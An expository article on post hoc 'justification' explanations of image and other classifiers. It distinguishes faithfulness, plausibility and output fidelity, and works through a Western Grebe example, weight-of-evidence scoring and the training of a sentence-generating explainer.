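# Explanations that cite reasons without following a model's computation (low-fidelity representors)

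## What a low-fidelity representor is

A low-fidelity representor is an explanation that gives reasons for a model's decision without any guarantee that those reasons produced it. "Representor" covers anything that stands in for the decision in a form a person can understand, such as a sentence, a short list of rules or a picture with certain regions highlighted. "Low-fidelity" means that the reasons are only loosely tied to the computation. Suppose one program labels a photograph "Western Grebe" and a second program adds "because it has a red eye". The bird may have a red eye, and red eyes may be typical of Western Grebes, but the first program may have based its label on something else, such as the water around the bird. Researchers mostly call such explanations justification explanations or post hoc rationalizations.

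### Classifiers and why they are hard to read

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, loan applications or film reviews, into a fixed set of classes. The class it picks for an input is the predicted label. Most classifiers compute a score for every class, often a probability, and pick the class with the highest score. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) takes the probability of the predicted class as the quantity that an explanation must account for.

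Modern classifiers learn their rules from examples instead of having people write them by hand. In the usual process, as Zerilli describes it in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, people assemble a training set of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an input with its correct label, and the system learns from these pairs how to label new inputs. The resulting model is often accurate, but it is also often too complex for a person to follow. A person can work through every calculation of a small linear model in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of terms is too long to take in at once, but a person can still inspect it piece by piece. Neither approach works for a deep neural network, because it passes the input through many layers of non-linear functions, so the effect of one pixel depends on the values of many others.

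Anyone who has the network can print every weight and every intermediate value, and the printout would be a complete account of how the network produced the label. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, reject this option because, for all but trivial problems, nobody could understand the printout or use it efficiently. An explanation for people therefore has to leave nearly everything out, and the difficulty is in how to choose what to keep.

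### The Western Grebe

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a system that writes a sentence to go with each label from a bird classifier. They contrast these sentences with descriptions and definitions. A description uses only the picture, and might mention a large bird on the water with a white neck and a black back. These details fit the grebe in their photograph, but they fit a Laysan albatross equally well. A definition uses only the class, so every picture of a species gets the same sentence, even when it doesn't fit. Their definition system's sentence for Downy Woodpeckers included a red spot on the head, which one of the photographed woodpeckers did not have.

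An explanation, in their sense, has to describe what is visible in the picture and distinguish the bird from other species. The explanation for the Western Grebe cites its long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye. The red eye matters most because it is visible in this picture and separates a Western Grebe from an albatross.

These facts are all about birds, not the classifier. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish introspection explanations, which describe how a model arrived at its output, from justification explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. Their example of an introspection explanation is "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", where a filter is a small pattern detector inside the network. The red-eye sentence is a justification. They built a justification system because people without detailed knowledge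 of computer vision may find justifications more useful.

A follow-up paper, *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), draws the distinction more sharply, describing a justification as discussing evidence that supports a decision "without necessarily reflecting" the network's decision process. When the paper's system was asked what a person in a photograph was doing, it answered "Skiing" and justified the answer by mentioning evidence such as the skis, the hill and the clothing. It also produced two attention maps, which show how heavily it weighted each region of the picture when choosing the answer and when writing the justification. It weighted the skis and the legs when choosing the answer, but it weighted other evidence, which the text mentioned, when writing the justification. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cites later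 work that casts doubt on whether attention maps show what a model relies on. Still, the mismatch is what one would expect if a system chose an answer and then separately composed reasons for it.

Other papers draw the same distinction under different names. *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (2019) contrasts introspections with "post-hoc rationalizations", in which a second neural network generates text to justify the output of the network that made the decision. *Rationalization* (2017), which deals with robots and other software agents, aims for the explanation a human would most likely give in the agent's place, which need not match the agent's true decision process. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a justification as explaining why a decision is good, but not necessarily how it was made.

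*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses "justification" in a more demanding sense, for reasons meant to make a decision acceptable to the people it affects, such as a rejected university applicant. The grebe sentence only has to show that the evidence in the picture fits the label. This weaker sense of "justification explanation" is the relevant one for low-fidelity representors.

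### Output fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

People praise explanations for at least three different things, and the words for them overlap badly.

Output fidelity is how often an explanation, or a substitute model that serves as one, yields the same output as the model it explains. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, give a formal version. Let B be the model and E an explanation that can itself make predictions, for example a short list of if-then rules. Their relative error is the average loss between the two over the data,

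L(E, B) = 𝔼[ℓ(E(x), B(x))],

and the fidelity of E is 1 − L(E, B). If ℓ is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match, fidelity is simply the share of cases on which E and B agree. The calculation is the one for ordinary accuracy, as *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes, except that the model's predictions take the place of the true labels.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports the factors and steps that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers do damage when they confuse the two, which is easy to do because a good explanation would have both.

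An explanation can have high output fidelity but low faithfulness. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models depend on age and criminal history and don't explicitly use race. But both factors correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a substitute model could predict the outputs fairly well with a rule of the form "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though that reason would be wrong. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool used in US bail and parole decisions. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal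 history. In Rudin's view, the fit did not support that conclusion, because COMPAS may well be non-linear and may not depend on race beyond those correlations.

An explanation can also omit a factor that the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani constructed a bail classifier that uses race and gender, and a rule list that explains it without mentioning either, citing features such as previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. They also proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity, L(E, B) = 0, and still mislead in this way. If the other features in the data are enough to reconstruct race, a rule over those features can reproduce every decision of a classifier that uses race directly, so comparing their outputs won't reveal the omission.

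Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of plausibility without faithfulness: systems with an extra text generator that learns from explanations written by people. The generator learns to produce the kind of reason a person would give, but nothing in that training ties the reason to the model. They imagine a judge who reads such an explanation next to a prediction of reoffending and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

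Explanations that are faithful but implausible are less familiar, but Zerilli recounts a famous example in which an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the presence of snow, because the wolves in its training pictures generally stood in snow and the huskies did not. "It is a wolf because there is snow" accurately reports how that classifier worked, but it is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. Camburu uses "correctness" for whether an explanation gives a sound argument for the task, and warns against mistaking it for faithfulness. In these terms, the snow explanation is faithful but incorrect, and the red-eye sentence may well be the reverse.

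Output fidelity is also distinct from plausibility. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scores explanation methods by turning their explanations into predictors. It acknowledges that a method spreading its predictive content over forty features would score well but be useless to a practitioner.

Output fidelity can also mislead when the explanation is a sentence. The system of Hendricks and colleagues starts its output with the predicted label, adds "because", and then appends the generated reasons. The label is taken directly from the classifier's output, so it would always match even if the reasons after "because" gave the wrong factors every time.

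### Two classifiers with the same label

The weakness of such explanations does not depend on bad engineering, and a few lines of notation are enough to show why. Write f for a classifier, x for an input and y = f(x) for the predicted label. The explainer is the system that produces the explanation. Suppose it works from the input and the label alone, so that the explanation is

e = g(x, y)

for some fixed function g. Now take two classifiers f₁ and f₂ that give x the same label, f₁(x) = f₂(x) = y. Then

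g(x, f₁(x)) = g(x, y) = g(x, f₂(x)).

Both classifiers receive the same explanation, however differently they work.

Let f₁ respond to the colour of the eye and f₂ to the stretch of open water behind the bird. On the same photograph both output "Western Grebe", and the explainer attaches "because it has a red eye" to both. The sentence is an accurate report of f₁ and a false report of f₂. A user who thought the two equally likely before reading it has no ground to think otherwise afterwards. In terms of probability,

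P(f | x, y, e) = P(f | x, y),

which means that to someone who already has the photograph and the label, the explanation is no evidence about which classifier produced the label. Sheh and Monteath offer a comparison that fits well here: infinitely many explanations are compatible with one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one data point, and only one of them matches the process that actually took place.

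The explanations still reveal nothing about the classifier beyond its labels if g chooses its words partly at random, as systems that write sentences often do, provided the random choices do not depend on the classifier. Collecting more explanations does not change this. Over a thousand photographs, the explanations for f₁ and f₂ can be expected to differ only where the labels differ, and the labels already show those differences. The conclusion does depend on g being fixed. If engineers fitted g to the inner workings of one particular classifier, g itself would carry information about that classifier, and the equation above would no longer be enough to prove the conclusion.

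Another objection is that f₁ and f₂ don't differ in any way that matters. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many existing tests of explanations rely on what they call the Model Assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state it without defending it. Anyone who accepts it will want identical explanations for models that make identical predictions, and an explainer of the form g(x, y) provides them. But the assumption concerns models that agree on every input, whereas the argument above needs agreement on only one. The eye classifier and the water classifier make different predictions for a photo of a grebe on dry land, so by the Model Assumption they reason differently, yet the explainer gave them the same explanation. The assumption also looks doubtful for models that do agree on every input. Lakkaraju and Bastani describe a classifier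 and a rule list that give the same outputs on all the data, even though one uses features that the other leaves out.

The red-eye sentence is right about f₁, but by luck, in the sense that the explainer would have produced the same words even if they had been wrong. The sentence still has some value, since it can draw the reader's attention to a real mark on the bird. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that is enough to justify a decision.

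### Why "low fidelity" is a matter of degree

The sentence generator that Hendricks and colleagues built receives the predicted label y and 8,192 numbers, h(x), from the penultimate layer of a bird classifier, the last stage before the classifier computes its scores. The explanation is therefore e = g(h(x), y), which is not quite g(x, y). Two classifiers that agree on the label but compute different internal features can receive different sentences, so the argument from two classifiers does not apply here in its current form.

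The classifier's final layer computes scores from the 8,192 numbers in h(x), giving some more weight than others. The sentence generator does not receive those weights. Two classifiers could produce the same 8,192 numbers and the same label, even if one relied on the numbers that track the eye and the other on those that track the water. The generator would give both the same explanation.

An explainer may also have access to the classifier's features but make little use of them. Hendricks and colleagues kept the photograph the same and changed the label. Given a picture of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species, the system described a red belly and a blue head, which the picture did not show. Given a Baltimore oriole with the same false label, it described red and yellow, fairly close to the bird's real yellow-orange, so the image had some influence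 as well. The reasons changed with the label even though the classifier's features for each photograph stayed the same.

Explainers that draw on a network's internals have, in Sheh and Monteath's phrase, "a partial grounding in the decision-making process". The explanation may use the same intermediate representations as the decision, but it isn't guaranteed to result from the same operation. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) grant that conditioning on both the predicted class and image features is an attempt at faithfulness, but they judge the result limited because the explainer is "not aware of the classifier's decision process". Park and colleagues describe the bird system as working without access to a specific model, which seems too strong given those 8,192 numbers.

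Surrogate models, which are simpler models fitted to imitate another model's outputs, belong on the same scale. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME, which alters the input slightly many times, records the classifier's output for each altered version, and fits a small model, typically a linear one, to the results. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate it with a refused loan, where the fitted model gives recent defaults a weight of 0.7, income −0.3 and age 0.2, which suggests that the defaults contributed most to the refusal. A surrogate like this depends on the classifier's behaviour at many points around x, whereas g(x, y) depends on its behaviour at only one. Blotting out the water in the grebe photograph should change the output of f₂ but not that of f₁, so LIME has a good chance of telling them apart. It cannot distinguish classifiers that also agree on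 all the altered inputs. The surrogate may also use different features from the classifier, because LIME deliberately describes the input in terms that people understand, such as whether a word is present, regardless of what the classifier computes with.

"Low-fidelity" has a narrower meaning in the literature on surrogates. Rudin applies it to a surrogate whose outputs often differ from the model's, and notes that one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. In "low-fidelity representor", "low-fidelity" describes the reasons given. A surrogate that matches every output can still be a low-fidelity representor if nothing ties the factors it cites to the factors the model used.

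Methods at the other end of the scale trace a prediction back through the network and report what they find there. Wojciechowski and colleagues built one, and say that its explanations are still not completely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation short enough to be useful approximates the computation and so loses part of it. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. That is hard to establish because nobody can observe a network's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests that can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

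Some of the vagueness would remain even if we knew every step of the process. Camburu imagines a program that scores film reviews by a fixed rule: 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. One respectable method finds the smallest set of words that suffices for that score, which is "nice" alone. Another, based on Shapley values from game theory, averages what each word adds when it joins the others in different orders. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.1 if "good" is already there, which averages to 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if "nice" is already there, which averages to 0.3. So an explanation that cites "good" is wrong by the first standard and nearly half right by the second, while one that cites "movie"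 is wrong by both.

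## Choosing reasons from facts about the class and facts about the case

An explainer that never uses the classifier still needs a way to choose which reasons to cite. For the grebe, it could cite the eye, the neck, the bill or the water. Explainers usually narrow the choice using class-level information (what is typical of Western Grebes and sets them apart from other birds) and instance-level information (what is present in this photograph).

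### Facts about the class

Field guides are an obvious first source of facts about a bird species. eBird, an online database of bird sightings, describes the Western Grebe as a large, long-necked bird with a very long, thin, yellow bill and a black cap that extends below its red eye. An explainer needs such a description split into separate attributes. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a language model to shorten species descriptions from a Cornell University field guide and extract individual visible attributes.

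Attribute tables already divide a description into separate facts. The standard table comes from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One crowdworker marked each photograph for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The marks are noisy, partly because one worker may call a belly red and another may call it reddish-brown. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) turned them into facts about species by majority vote. If more than half of the crows are marked as having black wings, every crow gets black wings. It then dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left 112. This filter may be sensible for training a classifier, but it is awkward for explaining one, because it removes attributes that only one or two species have, and those are about the best reasons anyone could give for naming a species.

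A language model can list attributes for any class from its name alone. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a problem because the lists aren't based on the images. The list for "strawberry" includes "red", but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, is colourless. The researchers also measured how much these lists help CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to choose among 1,000 classes. CLIP was right 59.5% of the time with the class name and the listed attributes together, 55.3% with the name alone, and 15.5% with the attributes alone. Most of its accuracy therefore came from the name, even though the lists look like evidence about the image.

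They propose choosing attributes by looking at pictures of the class. Choosing five per class this way from the same pool raised the attribute-only figure to 19.4%, and a larger vocabulary raised it to 23.8%. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also starts from pictures. One model describes ten images of each class, and a second merges the descriptions into a single account of their common, distinctive features.

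### Facts about the case

An explanation based only on class facts is a definition, and it may not fit the case. Hendricks and colleagues' definition system, for example, attributed a red spot to a woodpecker without one. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the table of attributes for each species disagreed with annotators' marks for individual photographs on about 18% of image-attribute pairs, and on about 16% when they kept only the marks that annotators were most certain of. Sometimes the bird's pose hid the relevant part, or males and females differed. Some of the disagreement came from annotator error, such as marking body and tail attributes on a photograph that showed only a head. Still, an explainer that took its reasons straight from the table would often cite something that nobody could see in the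 photograph.

Facts about the photograph alone have the opposite weakness. People have written several sentences about each CUB photograph, and many, like "This is a white bird with grey wings", are accurate but fit a lot of species. Hendricks and colleagues trained a program to guess the species from such sentences, and it was right for 22% of new ones. That is far better than chance among 200 species, but most of the sentences evidently did not give enough information to identify the species.

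An explainer can get facts about the photograph from an attribute detector, a program that takes the image and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each attribute, or directly from the classifier's image features. Both sources tend to include information about the class as well. A detector trained on the species-level table can score perfectly by recognising the species and looking up its row. Saralajew and colleagues checked for this with detectors that computed each attribute's score from one small patch of the picture, so that they could see which patch mattered. With species-level training, the score peaked near the right body part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, because the detectors were often inferring the wings and tail from the head. With training on the marks for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

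When they blurred the relevant part of the bird, the attribute scores of the well-known Concept Embedding Model fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. A "striped wing" output from a detector like this may therefore be little more than another guess at the species, and an explainer that combines it with a species table would then be using the class facts twice.

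Kanehira and Harada (2018), in *Learning to Explain with Complemental Examples*, built an explainer that receives both the photograph and the predicted label. It outputs single attributes, such as "throat color is white", along with ten example photographs. Another program then tries to recover the classifier's label from these attributes and examples. On CUB it recovered the label 59.8% of the time. This fell only to 49.2% when they blanked out the photograph while generating the explanation, but to 2% when they blanked out the label. The explanations pointed to the predicted class fairly well even though only 43.6% of the stated attribute values matched the annotations, against 12.5% for random choice.

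General-purpose models once had a similar weakness. Kim and Ji (2024) found in *Finer* that vision-language models, including GPT-4V, listed attributes that matched a species' Wikipedia article more closely when given the species' name than when given its picture. Those models are now old, and the comparison slightly favored names, because a photograph may not show everything the article describes.

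### A worked example

Suppose the explainer has both kinds of information and must choose among three attributes of a photograph labelled "Western Grebe". All the numbers here are invented. The rivals are other waterbirds, and each attribute a gets the score

score(a) = c(a) × ln[ P(a | class) / P(a | rivals) ],

where P(a | class) is how often photographs of Western Grebes show the attribute, P(a | rivals) is how often photographs of the rivals do, and c(a) is the detector's confidence that this photograph shows it.

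| Attribute | P(a \| class) | P(a \| rivals) | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red eye | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.76 |
| White neck | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Water in the background | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The logarithm in this formula is an old statistical quantity, the weight of evidence, which Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted for explaining classifiers. It comes from Bayes' rule, which in logarithmic form is

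ln[ P(class | a) / P(rivals | a) ] = ln[ P(class) / P(rivals) ] + ln[ P(a | class) / P(a | rivals) ].

The last term is how far the attribute should shift the odds. A red eye multiplies the odds of a Western Grebe by nine, and a white neck by 1.8. Water hardly changes them, because nearly all the rivals are on water too.

Multiplying by the confidence is a rule of thumb. If there is a 0.8 chance that the eye is red, there is also a 0.2 chance that it is not, which would count against a Western Grebe. Averaging over both possibilities gives scores of 1.32, 0.37 and 0.05, which does not change the order here.

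The explainer cites the top two: "This is a Western Grebe because it has a red eye and a white neck." If both detections are correct, the explanation is true of the photograph, and both features are typical of the species and more common in it than in its rivals.

Now look at the classifier. Each attribute counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and the classifier computes

logit = −2 + 5(water) + 0.5(red eye) + 0.5(white neck),

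which it converts into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). With all three attributes present the logit is 4 and the probability of "Western Grebe" is 0.98. Take away the red eye and the white neck, which are the only reasons in the explanation, and the probability is still 0.95. Take away only the water and it drops to 0.27, so the label changes. (Removing an input in this way is called ablation. It is trivial with three inputs and a good deal harder with a real photograph.)

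The explanation left out the one thing that mattered. Better bird data would not have helped, because nothing in the scoring formula comes from the classifier. As with the earlier eye and water classifiers, swapping the classifier's weights for the red eye and the water would leave the explanation unchanged.

This classifier, which labels any bird on water a Western Grebe, could have seemed accurate if its training pictures had set grebes against woodland birds. Water would then have been an excellent cue, much as snow was for the wolves, and a test on similar pictures would have shown high accuracy. Anyone who tested it on waterbirds would notice the errors, because 90% of the rivals' photographs show water and it would get most of them wrong.

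When the model is a black box, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose making the scores depend on it by estimating the probabilities from its predictions instead of the true labels. P(a | class) then becomes the share of photographs with the attribute among those the classifier *labelled* "Western Grebe". The classifier here outputs "Western Grebe" if and only if there is water, so the two probabilities for water become 1 and 0, and water's score has no upper limit. But the scores still measure correlation, so ripples or reflections would score nearly as high as the water whether or not the classifier used them. Rudin found the same problem with race in the models of rearrest.

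### Which rivals to compare with

Whether a feature is distinctive depends on the rivals it is compared against. Suppose the rivals in the example were woodland birds and only 5% of their photographs showed water. The water would then score ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, well above the red eye. The explainer would cite the water and be right about the classifier, but only because somebody had chosen different rivals.

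The red eye's score also depends on the comparison species. A red eye separates a Western Grebe from a Laysan albatross, but eBird's *Clark's Grebe* page describes a very similar bird with a red eye. If red eyes are equally common in both grebes, the score is ln(0.9/0.9) = 0. The black cap is a better mark, because it ends just above the eye in Clark's Grebe and extends below it in the Western. Field guides therefore give different marks for each look-alike. All About Birds' *Western Grebe Similar Species Comparison* uses the cap and bill colour to separate the Western from Clark's Grebe, a stouter bill to identify the Red-necked Grebe, and a shorter neck and heavy, all-dark bill to identify the Common Loon.

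Pooling every other species into one group of rivals is simple, but it hides the effect of close rivals. For example, a Western Grebe might have 199 equally weighted rivals. Clark's Grebe, the one people are likely to confuse with it, has a red eye in 90% of its photographs, and each of the others has one in 10%. The pooled probability of a red eye is then 0.104. Before the confidence is applied, the red eye gets 2.16, only slightly less than the 2.20 it would get if Clark's Grebe were also at 10%.

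Comparing every pair of species would be thorough, but 200 species make 19,900 pairs. *Follow-Up Differential Descriptions* (2023) compares only the classes most similar to the image, and uses a language model to describe the visual differences between each pair. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) choose the rival species by finding the most similar photograph of another species. Another option that takes little computation is to use the class with the classifier's second-highest score. The explanation then depends on slightly more of the classifier than its label, but still not on the features behind the scores.

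Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rule out competing classes in stages. In their medical example, they first explain why a viral disease is more likely than a bacterial one, then why flu is more likely than other viral diseases. If each stage removes about half of the remaining classes, narrowing 200 species to one takes about eight stages. An explanation with that many stages is too long for a caption, but it could suit a user who wants to ask about one group at a time.

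### How many reasons to cite

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, describe two common rules for shortening a ranked list of features. One keeps a fixed number of features, and the other keeps the top features until they cover a set share of the total importance. In the grebe example, the red eye has 75% of the total score, and the eye and neck together have 98%. Under the second rule, an explanation would cite only the eye if the required share were 70%, and both features if it were 90%.

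The explainer could also cite only reasons that exceed a minimum score. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention the statistician I. J. Good's rule of thumb, which is to show only evidence with a weight above 2. In natural logarithms, this means evidence more than about 7.4 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The red eye passes with a score of 2.20, but multiplying by the explainer's confidence lowers the score to 1.76, which fails and leaves no reason to cite. None of these rules seems clearly right, and the choice probably has to depend on what the user needs.

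A longer list of reasons is also more likely to contain an error. If the confidences of 0.8 and 0.9 are accurate and the errors are independent, citing the eye alone is correct 80% of the time, while citing both features is entirely correct 72% of the time. Near-duplicates such as "long neck" and "slender neck" could also each get a high score, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. Adding up separate scores treats the attributes as independent within each class, which is the naive Bayes assumption. The exact calculation scores each attribute given the ones already counted. This removes the double counting but makes the scores depend on the order in which attributes are counted.

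A short list of concepts can be enough for accurate classification. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) classified images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses by adding up weights of evidence for visual concepts extracted from a neural network. With one of the networks they tried, seven concepts were enough to match the accuracy of the original network, which used 2,048 features. Their scores replaced the network's final layer, so the evidence shown to the user also determines the new system's output. Matching accuracy does not show that the original network relied on those seven concepts.

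### When the predicted label is wrong

An explainer that takes the label as given will cite the reasons that best support it, even if the label is wrong. Suppose the photograph shows a brown duck on a pond, and the invented classifier responds to the water and outputs "Western Grebe" with a probability of 0.95. The detectors give confidences of 0.1 for a red eye, 0.2 for a white neck and 1.0 for water, so the three features score 0.22, 0.12 and 0.05. If the explainer always cites the two features with the highest scores, it will again produce "because it has a red eye and a white neck", though the duck has neither.

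A minimum score would prevent this. The explainer could then report that no feature on its list supports the label, which would be a useful warning even though it has no information about how the classifier works. Multiplying by the confidence is a harmful shortcut here because it ignores the evidence from missing features. Averaging over both possibilities, as before, gives −1.76 for the eye and −1.17 for the neck, so the duck's appearance counts heavily against the label.

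Near misses are harder to catch. If the classifier labels a Clark's Grebe "Western Grebe", the red eye and white neck are really there, and the scores can be exactly the same as for a correct label, so the explanation is just as convincing. Only a comparison with Clark's Grebe would reveal the error, and the explainer would need a detector for the edge of the black cap to make it. Even that may not settle the label, since eBird advises birdwatchers to leave some intermediate birds unidentified, which a classifier that must pick one of its classes can't do.

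The explainer could also present evidence about several labels instead of defending one. The skin-lesion tool lets the user select any of the seven diagnoses and shows the evidence for and against it, so a doctor who doubts one diagnosis can check the evidence for another. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with a related method, in which people made more accurate decisions when shown evidence for and against each hypothesis than when given a recommendation. They also relied less on the system, and were slightly more likely to rely on it too little.

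## Training an explainer and checking its sentences against the image

The scoring formula in the grebe example needs someone to supply a table of attributes and set the rules for citing them. In 2016 Hendricks and colleagues did without both by training a neural network to choose the reasons and put them into words. They trained it on photographs, species labels and sentences people had written about birds. The system often cited things that were not in the picture, and researchers spent the next two years trying to fix that. Developers now mostly use much larger models that handle images and text together, but the older designs are small enough to examine one component at a time.

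### The network and its inputs

The training data were the CUB photographs and five human descriptions of each. People wrote these descriptions for a different project and often left out features a birdwatcher would mention. For instance, not everyone who described a Bronzed Cowbird mentioned its striking red eyes. The network had to learn from such descriptions which features distinguish a species.

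The explainer takes two inputs from the bird classifier, which names the right species 84% of the time. One is h(x), the 8,192 numbers from the classifier's penultimate layer. The other is the predicted label, which enters as a class vector. Hendricks and colleagues made these vectors by training a separate captioning network on the bird sentences and averaging its internal state over the training sentences for each species. The vector for "Western Grebe" therefore summarises how people describe Western Grebes and contains no information about how the classifier recognises them.

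Besides the final-layer weights, the explainer also lacks the probability of the label and the scores of the other 199 species.

Two stacked LSTMs generate the sentence one word at a time. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes a sequence while keeping a memory of earlier items. The lower LSTM takes the previous word as input. The upper LSTM takes the lower one's output, h(x) and the class vector, and computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The system draws the next word from these probabilities and continues until it draws an end marker.

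The class vector helps when the picture is ambiguous. If a red mark could be an eye or an eyebrow, the vector shifts the probabilities towards whichever is usual for the species. But it also lets the system mention a typical feature that the bird in the picture doesn't have.

### The training objective

Training minimises

L_R − λ 𝔼[R_D(w̃)],

where L_R is the relevance loss, R_D(w̃) is a reward for a sentence w̃ that the network has generated, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

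The relevance loss is the usual one for captioning networks:

L_R = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀:ₜ, I, C).

Here I is the image, C is the species, w₀:ₜ is the human sentence up to word t, and N is the number of examples in a batch. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but minimising that version would make the human words less likely.) If the network gives the next human word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the sum, and if it gives 0.01, the word adds 4.6. The network lowers this loss by predicting what a person wrote about this photograph, so the loss mainly encourages it to state facts about the photograph.

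With this loss alone, the network would tend to produce sentences like "This is a white bird with grey wings", because people wrote plenty of them. The reward pushes it towards facts about the class. It comes from the sentence classifier, the program mentioned earlier that guesses the species from a human sentence. Hendricks and colleagues kept this program fixed while they trained the explainer. The reward is

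R_D(w̃) = p(C | w̃),

the probability that the sentence classifier gives to the correct species when its only input is the generated sentence. One human sentence, about a mostly black bird with a little red and yellow in its wing, scored 0.99 for Red-winged Blackbird. The sentence about the white bird, which fits many species, should score much lower.

The reward makes training harder. Networks normally learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This works for L_R because the human words are fixed and their probabilities change smoothly. But the reward depends on sampled words, and a tiny change in a weight usually leaves a sampled word the same and occasionally switches it, for example from "red" to "black", so there is no slope to follow. The average reward over all possible sentences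 does have a slope, but that average has too many terms to add up, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sentences.

Hendricks and colleagues got around this with a policy-gradient estimate, using an algorithm called REINFORCE. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇𝔼[R_D] = Σ R_D(w̃) ∇p(w̃) = Σ p(w̃) R_D(w̃) ∇log p(w̃) = 𝔼[R_D(w̃) ∇log p(w̃)].

The last expression is an average over sentences drawn from the network, so a sample of sentences gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of it. In practice, the system generates a sentence, scores it, and raises its probability in proportion to the score.

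For example, suppose the network can write only "red eye", with probability 0.2 and reward 0.6, or "black back", with probability 0.8 and reward 0.1. A single number θ controls the choice, with p(red eye) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Sampling "red eye" gives an estimate of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which raises θ, and sampling "black back" gives 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02, which lowers θ slightly. The average is 0.2 × 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.08, which equals the slope of the expected reward. Over many samples, the network shifts towards "red eye".

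The sentence classifier never receives the photograph, so a sentence can get the full reward by citing a feature that is typical of the species but missing from the photograph. The relevance loss is the only part of the training that discourages this.

Neither part of the objective depends on how the bird classifier reached its label. The relevance loss compares the explainer's words with a person's, and the reward compares the explainer's words with the true species. If the classifier's final layer gave no weight to the eye, a sentence citing red eyes would score just as well.

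### What the reduced versions show

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked the photograph, the label or the reward.

| System | Photo | Label | Reward | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank | Expert rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | yes | no | no | 42.0 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Definition | no | yes | no | 43.8 | 42.6 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Definition with reward | no | yes | yes | 51.7 | 48.8 | 15.5 | – |
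| Label without reward | yes | yes | no | 44.7 | 40.9 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Reward without label | yes | no | yes | 51.9 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Full system | yes | yes | yes | 56.7 | 52.3 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

CIDEr measures how many phrases a generated sentence shares with the human sentences for the same photograph, giving rare phrases more weight. Class similarity applies the same measure to all the human sentences for the species. For class rank, the researchers sorted the 200 species by that similarity and recorded the true one's position, so lower is better. These three scores cover only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. For the last column, two experienced birdwatchers ranked the explanations from five of the systems on 91 photographs, with 1 as the best.

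The definition system never receives the photograph, yet its sentences matched what people wrote about the photograph slightly better than the description system's did. A bird's species evidently predicts much of what a person will say about it. CIDEr therefore can't separate features that a system detected in the photograph from features it guessed from the label.

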